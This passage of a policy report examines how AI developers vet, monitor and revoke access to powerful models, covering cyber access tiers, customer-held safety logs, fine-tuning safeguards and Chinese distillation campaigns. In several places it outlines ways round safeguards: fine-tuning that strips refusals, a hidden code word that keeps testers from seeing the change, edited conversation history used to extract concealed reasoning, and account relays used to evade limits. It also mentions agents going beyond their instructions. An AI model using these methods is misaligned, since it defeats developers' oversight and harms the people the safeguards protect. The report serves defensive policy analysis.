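Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. Customers must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can now do so in their own cloud storage.

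In the system described in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) and Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the customer provides the storage and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit records. The system writes encrypted records there, which can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. The cloud service periodically runs Anthropic's software over these records to look for signs of sophisticated attacks. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, says the scans take 15 minutes. If the software finds something, it opens a "Safety Case" for the customer's security staff, who decide what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot see the text behind it.

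The checks on individual requests and the usage policy are unchanged. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| | Where the text stays | Who at the developer can read it | What automated checks can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default API terms | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Staff who review possible abuse | Requests over the period |
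| Zero data retention without the newer systems | Nowhere, once the provider has processed the request | Nobody | One request at a time |
| Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, for 30 days | A few approved reviewers | Requests over the period |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Nobody | Related requests |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Nobody | Requests over a rolling period |

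Enterprise Frontier Safeguards suits some threats much better than others. If a thief has stolen an employee's login, the customer's own security team is the right group to tell, because they can ask the employee whether the requests were theirs. The same is true if an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. But if the customer is the attacker, the system sends the detailed alert to the attacker. Anthropic then has only its own alert, without the text that would show whether it was a false alarm. Anthropic presumably relies on a procedural control, admitting only organisations that are unlikely to do this. Storing each customer's text separately may also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads requests across several customers' accounts, since nobody can compare the texts.

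The new system also makes the customer responsible for sorting out false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security department now has to staff the alert queue. Harmful requests are probably rarer inside a well-run bank than among the general public, so a larger share of the bank's alerts will be false. If one request in a million were harmful, the illustrative classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Looking at patterns should do better, but Anthropic has not published how much better. The bank's staff know their colleagues, so they can probably clear a false alarm faster than Anthropic could. But Exame reports that they cannot directly read the encrypted records, so they may have to use the firm's other records.

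On Anthropic's own platform, the beta applies to requests through the main interface for sending messages to Claude, but it does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of bulk jobs or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents. The gap for agents is notable because both companies cite long-running agents as a reason for monitoring over time.

Between the September announcement and the system's release, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. It had called retention essential a few weeks earlier, and these were some of its largest customers. Anthropic said it wanted a smooth transition. It may have judged these customers to be low-risk, or it may have worried about losing them to OpenAI.

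OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention on particular models for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. Under one form of withdrawal, it stores the text encrypted and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. Under the other, which it can use when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. Zero retention therefore gives customers strong protection in ordinary circumstances, but OpenAI decides when to make these exceptions.

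According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide customers' text from the company even while its model processes it. The classifiers would then have to run inside the same sealed environment as the model. If they flagged Marta's question about her mail server, OpenAI could learn that they had flagged something but would need her help to find out why.

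## How is it decided who may use the most dangerous capabilities?

Someone checking whether her firm's mail server can be broken into may send a model the same question as an intruder trying to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it. A better classifier can't tell which, because the text of the request doesn't show what the sender intends.

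Any single rule for all users will either block some legitimate work or allow some misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Developers address this with vetted access, keeping the strict rule for the public and relaxing it for people they have checked.

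An example with invented numbers shows why vetting can work even if the checks are imperfect. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful, or one in 1,000. Vetted users send half of the requests, and the vetting keeps out 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Among vetted users, one request in 10,000 is now harmful, so the developer can reasonably answer nearly all of them. Among everyone else, the rate rises to about one in 530, but refusing requests from this group inconveniences fewer honest people because many of them are now vetted users. The result depends on how many harmful requests the vetting keeps out, and no developer has published that figure.

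### OpenAI's route: verify first, then add tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. Verification was automated at first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals could verify their identity and businesses could request access for a team. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

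In April OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. By the end of that month it had restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out the August version of the scheme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general-purpose models without the filters that normally run alongside them. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, and is meant for people who look for unknown flaws or write exploits (working methods of breaking in through a flaw).

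OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse them, so OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. The test is a poor measure of how useful Blue is for ordinary defence, since OpenAI built the test from the requests that a general model is most likely to refuse. But the results show that "trusted access" can mean very different things at neighbouring tiers.

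OpenAI requires individuals seeking trusted cyber access to pass a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to sign in, and anyone without one reverts to public access. OpenAI also uses monitoring, restrictions on use and signed declarations.

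OpenAI became more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced that a small group of "alpha testers" would get Astra's advanced security capabilities first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra itself was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days of its launch on 3 September.

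OpenAI also assesses the risk of users who never applied for anything. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. *Path to Astra* gives no criteria for this assessment, so customers may not know that they are in this group or how to leave it.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The company also tightened identity and account checks for the release and trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

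### Anthropic's route: a short list, then applications

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but the announcement offered other organisations no such route. Anthropic based its selection on the software, not the person, because it wanted the model to go to those whose systems make up a large part of what attackers worldwide can target.

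The June expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications across more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among them.

Other security teams could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos.

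| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | A record in security testing, such as certifications or credits for reported flaws | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
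| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Marta could install a patch without any of this, since the public models will help with known flaws, but she might need it to confirm that the flaw really lets someone into her own server. In April, Glasswing was not looking for applicants like her or her firm. Now her firm could apply for Defense Access. One of its account administrators would supply the firm's legal name, address and registration number, describe Marta's work, and declare that staff sign in with more than a password and that the firm replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys at this tier. If Marta applied alone, she would need a passport or similar document and possibly a live selfie.

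Individuals cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access on their own. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a recent report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. An in-house team can cite conference talks or a certified security programme. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough, and prefers public registries that it can check.

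*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage attacks, five times each at each level of access. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access is therefore still far from unrestricted, and most of the danger comes with Red Team Access. The test doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against someone who disguised an attack as something else.

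Anthropic forbids approved users at every tier from using the model for extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock services offline. A security company can't pass its access on to clients, but its staff may use the model for a client if Anthropic has approved that service and the client receives only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products whose users write their own prompts.

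### One model sold as two products

The tiers build on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a single model that Anthropic has offered since June with two sets of safeguards. The set that applies depends on what the customer has been approved for.

TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November at the same price. Most customers would hardly notice a difference between them. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

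With this design, Anthropic does not need to train a second model and can move the boundary without retraining. It moved the boundary with Fable 5.1, which the public can use to find software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because of this change.

The weakness is that the public model contains the restricted capability, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches what Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers. OpenAI's separate training for Red avoids this only in part, because GPT-5.6 Sol is also highly capable if its refusals are bypassed. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws. In both companies' schemes, vetting mostly decides who faces the safeguards, which still have to hold against everyone who was not approved.

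The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that these products lift safeguards in different fields and don't form successive levels of access. Approval for security work lifts the cyber safeguards but leaves the biology ones in place, and the biology programme that Anthropic was then planning would do the reverse. Anthropic's guide for applicants confirms this for security work. The separation is sensible, since a record of finding software flaws doesn't show whether somebody should have help with biological viruses.

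Since August, Anthropic has also offered some of Mythos's ability without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that business customers can run it inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. Customers get a list of flaws in their own software, which covers most of what a defender wants but would be far less than an attacker is looking for. This arrangement is close to Shevlane's original idea of a tool with a narrow purpose.

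### Biology

Both companies have equivalent programmes for life scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and considers their governance, biosafety and security controls. For trusted access to biology research, OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. A cancer institute would easily pass if it asked for help with tumour genetics, but would have to explain a request about the transmissibility of a livestock virus.

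Alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a biology programme developed with the US government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos 5.2 to approved researchers.

Biological research depends more on institutions than security research does. Dangerous work with pathogens needs a laboratory, which usually comes with an employer, a budget and a safety officer that a developer can ask about. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, do much useful security work from home, so a security programme limited to institutions would exclude many of the people it was meant for.

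### How long should the list be?

OpenAI and Anthropic began the year with opposite approaches to access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) is based on the premise that advanced capabilities "should reach defenders broadly", with access expanding as trust grows. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its strongest model.

The argument for a short list rests partly on how many people use the same software. If the Linux Foundation's engineers use Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits, with or without access to the model. A few well-placed organisations can therefore help many people while the developer monitors a manageable number of accounts. In April, Anthropic also thought its safeguards were not ready for a model this strong, and planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first.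 It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, so giving defenders a head start was valuable.

By Anthropic's count, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. But in October, when Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a programme to help critical infrastructure and open-source software, it conceded that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

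OpenAI's case for broad access starts with the people such a list leaves out. Marta's server may be unsafe because of how her predecessor set it up, and no engineer at the Linux Foundation will ever see that setup. OpenAI argued in February that many capable models, some with open weights, would soon be available from other providers, and in August that defenders had a narrowing window to prepare. If attackers will get the capability anyway, refusing it to a hospital's security team mostly hurts the hospital. A short list also gives the companies on it an advantage over competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power in the industry because they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

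The disagreement depends largely on how soon attackers can get something comparable elsewhere. A short list of approved users gives defenders a real lead if attackers have to wait a year, but mainly holds back the defenders who are not on it if the wait is only a few weeks. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, which is long enough for large firms to repair a great deal but too short for most small ones.

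By the autumn the companies' policies had mostly converged. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and aims to answer within two days. On 30 November, it extended Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). When OpenAI had a model it considered critical, it began with a small, unnamed group. This suggests that the companies disagreed in the spring partly because they had different models at the time. A company with a much stronger model than before wants to give access to only a few users, and it admits more as its safeguards improve and its rivals catch up.

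OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive work, while Anthropic accepts only organisations for its equivalent tier. Anthropic includes Mythos at every tier and varies the safeguards, whereas OpenAI reserves its specialised models for Red. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's middle tier, leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

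### What the checks can and cannot establish

Vetting is good at confirming facts that others have already recorded. A passport and a selfie tie an account to a person, a business register shows that a company exists, and public credit for reporting a flaw shows that an applicant has done this work before. These checks exclude people who won't give their names, probably including many ordinary criminals. They can also be quick. The researcher writing in AppSec Santa had a request blocked in the morning and was approved by the afternoon.

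An applicant's purpose is harder to verify, because the developer mostly has to take their word for it. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system being tested approves each test in advance, and asks organisations to "attest" to background checks on their staff. A false declaration gives Anthropic grounds to remove the customer, but Anthropic has to detect it by other means.

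Checks at sign-up cannot establish what an approved person will want next year, or what every colleague with access wants now. If 200 organisations each filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of the model. If one security professional in 10,000 would abuse it for money, out of a grudge or under threat, the chance that the 5,000 include at least one such person would be about 39%.

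Anthropic may also turn an organisation away because outsiders could put pressure on it. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over its access, and promises more caution towards companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest company may therefore fail the vetting because its government can order it to cooperate. Government approval has also decided some cases directly, as when Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

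Developers try to make up for weaknesses in the approval process with controls that apply afterwards. Seat limits, short-lived keys and hardware passkeys make it harder for unauthorised people to get access to an account, although some did use Mythos Preview. Anthropic also makes data retention a default condition of membership.

However, monitoring is least informative about the people with the most access. A month of requests for exploits would be alarming from an accountant but normal from a professional security tester. If that tester began attacking a target without the owner's consent, the requests could look exactly the same, because the developer has never seen the contract that sets out what the tester may attack. Nobody seems to have published an independent study of how users behave after they are approved, so developers' confidence in their vetting is based on the cases they have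 noticed.

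## Can a hosted model be protected from modification and copying?

Vetting and monitoring work only while customers depend on the developer's copy of the model. A customer who could modify that copy, or build something nearly as good elsewhere, would not need anyone's approval. Hosting protects a model fairly well against modification but much less well against copying, because customers can train other models on its answers.

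### Altering a model without holding it

Suppose Marta's accounting firm wants a model that writes to clients in the firm's style. She uploads several hundred past letters, each paired with an instruction that should produce it. The developer fine-tunes a private version of its model on these examples, and the firm's software requests that version by name. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete the version at any time.

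Shevlane described this arrangement in 2022, when OpenAI was still planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. He suggested that developers vet each proposed modification on safety and ethical grounds, which would restore some of the freedom users have with open-source software.

A customer can also use such a service to remove safeguards, as researchers have done with a closed model. Researchers have found that even ordinary uploaded examples can weaken refusals somewhat, perhaps because training on examples that always comply with requests teaches the model to comply.

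In response, providers began to screen the examples that customers upload and to test the fine-tuned model before customers can use it. Testing works without identifying which examples did the damage. But a customer could train the model to drop its refusals only when a request contains a certain code word, and a tester who didn't know the word wouldn't notice. Fine-tuning doesn't change the separate classifiers that check requests and answers, so the provider can still catch this later and withdraw the model.

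### Protecting a copy on the user's device

Developers can also build protections into a copy that runs on the user's own hardware, such as weights that work only with a secret key. Shevlane adds that a protected chip can store the key. A method called MimosaNet makes a model break when anyone tries to fine-tune it, by adding weights that don't affect its performance until somebody alters them. Developers can also distil the model into a smaller one with a simpler structure, which hides the original's design and is harder to fine-tune. As with ordinary software, they can convert the model into machine code or seal it inside hardware that is difficult to open.

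Shevlane thought these protections were weaker than hosting because the attacker holds what the developer is trying to protect. A determined attacker might recover a model from machine code, especially as the tools improve. An attacker can also fail repeatedly in private, whereas failed attempts on a hosted model leave a record.

None of these methods stops distillation either. Someone with a valid key can ask a local model as many questions as the hardware allows. The developer of a hosted model can at least count the questions, and Shevlane suggested quotas for this reason.

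### What each answer gives away

If an engineer asks a strong model to find the fault in a program, and the model explains and fixes it, the engineer gets a working program and also a solved problem that could help train another model. Answers good enough to pay for are usually good enough to train on, so a developer cannot sell them without also supplying training data.

Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told American senators in April 2026 that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Today it is commonly used to generate training data for language models.

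A rival can use a strong model in other ways too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against the practice, describes developers who have the strong model correct errors in an existing dataset or grade the work of the model they are training. If the strong model only grades the work, the rival's training data may contain no sentences it wrote, even though its judgement has shaped the result.

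The model's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that developers usually hide the full reasoning from users. But a user can show the model a finished answer and ask it to imagine the steps that led to it. These steps may differ from the hidden ones and still be good enough to train on.

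Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model by distilling it. A company that distils still has to train its own model with its own chips and engineers, though the borrowed answers let it speed up or skip some stages.

### How three companies stayed under the limits

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and breaks the exchanges down by company.

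| | Exchanges | What the company sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data and infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

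The 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. If each account ran for a month, it would have sent about 22 requests a day, which is not unusual for a programmer. A limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers.

A lower limit would mostly have made the companies open more accounts. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account, they would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000, and the programmer with 22 requests a day would have run out within a week. The companies reached Claude through relays, which replaced each banned account with a new one. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

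Usage varied around that average. Anthropic linked Moonshot to "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 requests each. That is still modest for a business that has built a product on a model. Anthropic also says that Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might write that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

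Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on what he called "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with prompts that trick models into breaking their rules. Asia Times quotes him as conceding that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they could look comparable on selected tests.

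According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum commits the government to sharing information about the campaigns with American companies, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. It announced no sanctions, and Lawfare doubted it would worry the Chinese laboratories much. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

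On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing six companies of distilling American models since late 2024. Anthropic had already accused all of them except StepFun and Z.AI. It named three in its February announcement and, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, blamed Alibaba in June for the largest known campaign against Claude. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

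The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that they described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of saying that Beijing ordered them. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for $5.6 million, saying the figure leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation.

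### How much the copying helped

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner had told the senators in April that it was probably not even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She relied on public information, and the agencies may know things that she did not. But CyberScoop's account suggests that they inferred the importance of distillation largely from its scale, and a company can distill a great deal without gaining much from it.

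CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI puts the whole fine-tuning dataset of DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that if the companies divided the total equally, each one's share would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

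An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 dataset, but the shares were far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's contain at least 120 billion. The figures therefore support a large effect for MiniMax better than for DeepSeek, the company that made distillation famous, although Anthropic can only count the exchanges it detected.

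CNAS also argues that competitive companies would not have made this effort for no benefit. That is true, but the effort may have been cheap enough to be worthwhile even for a small improvement. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Measuring the gain from distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this. It also notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in mathematics and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could companies' decisions to spend limited computing power on the skills customers pay for.

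Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle even a single case. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who replied that the evidence was lacking, some of whom pointed to technical innovations in the model. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic released Fable in June, about five weeks before K3 appeared, so Fable could have contributed to some late fine-tuning but hardly to more. This timing has no bearing on the 17 other models on the agencies' list.

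### Ordinary practice or theft?

AI companies routinely make their cheaper models by distilling their own larger ones, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do something similar. Academics distil commercial models for research, which Toner says most people in the field accept as long as the result does not compete with the original. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation. He objected to doing it covertly and at scale to take proprietary technology.

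Distillation is not illegal in itself. According to Toner, all three American companies that reported campaigns treated them as breaches of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. She thinks recreating a competitor's training data might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret. The complaint about false accounts is stronger, since a company distilling a model openly would not need them, but Anthropic's ban on customers in China also gave the accused companies a reason to hide.

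China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. In July Beijing had accused American companies of training on the outputs of Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The American companies are also in an awkward position because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

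None of the six named companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's similar accusation by February, when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covered Anthropic's accusation.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. It also used the accusations to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Anthropic argued that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits are failing, because much of that progress came from American models and large-scale distillation needs advanced chips anyway. The argument may be right, but it depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress, which nobody has measured.

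The claim that the practice is widespread has better support. Toner called the evidence strong. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Those documents come from the Chinese side, so they are more persuasive than a competitor's complaint, although using a model's answers is a much less serious charge than running thousands of false accounts.

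### Raising the cost of copying

By its February announcement, Anthropic had built software that looks for coordinated accounts and attempts to extract reasoning. It had also tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security researchers, because distillers had often opened accounts through those programmes. In October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it stopped customers from editing conversation history. Programs that use an API usually send the whole conversation with each request, so a customer could rewrite the model's earlier replies to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

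Developers also share information about suspicious accounts, because when a distiller spreads requests over several providers, each provider sees only some of the requests. But Toner has heard privately that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit this sharing, for fear of breaking competition law. She asked the Justice Department to make clear that cooperation on security is allowed.

The safeguards on a model's use also make it slightly harder to copy. Someone who distils the public Fable cannot easily collect working exploits, because Fable's safeguards block them. General programming skill can still be copied, and this is what Moonshot and MiniMax were after. The copy has only the safeguards its new owner gives it. Kimi K3's were very weak, although a company that trained its model without distilling another could have neglected them just as easily.

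The three agencies also recommended that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This might spoil a distiller's training set without prompting it to open new accounts. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and never know. A customer who is refused can rephrase or complain, but Marta would install a bad fix on her mail server. False alarms are common when harmful requests are rare, so a developer would need to be very sure of its suspicions before doing this.

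Copying has continued despite these measures. Anthropic's September count was nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, according to The Business Times, about twelve times the February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase. In late November, unnamed sources told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. If they are right, Moonshot relied on American models more than its denial suggests, because losing those models' answers would hardly slow a company that didn't need them. The US government announced tighter limits on chip sales to China the same month, which will make it harder to tell how much of any later delay comes from the safeguards.

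## Can access be taken back once it has been given?

A developer that hosts its model can cut off most customers completely, which Shevlane counts among the main advantages of hosting. But a company that has trained its own model on Claude's answers keeps that model when Anthropic closes its accounts. Customers can also lose a tool they rely on through no fault of their own. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their launch.

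### Five levels of revocation

Marta's accounting firm could lose access in five ways. The developer could close her account. It could disable the API key of the bookkeeping program through which her colleagues use the model, which would remove the feature for everyone who uses that program. It could withdraw one capability, so that the model would still write letters but no longer help her test the mail server. It could stop serving her country, or it could switch the model off for everyone.

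| Level | Who can trigger it | How fast it takes effect | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | The developer, or the business whose product the person uses | Within moments of the decision | Try to open another account |
| An application | The developer or a reseller | Within moments, for all the application's users | Move the application to another model |
| A capability | The developer, by changing a filter or an approval | As soon as the change goes live | Use the model for everything else |
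| A region | The developer, or a government that orders it | Quickly for internet addresses, more slowly for company ownership | Disguise their location |
| A whole model | The developer, or a government that orders it | Hours in an emergency, weeks or months in a planned retirement | Use a different model |

The slow part of revoking access is usually noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. A ban may have only a brief effect, since the user can come back under another name and some relays replace banned accounts automatically. Providers can also revoke access for reasons other than misuse. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the model access it supplied to the code editor Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

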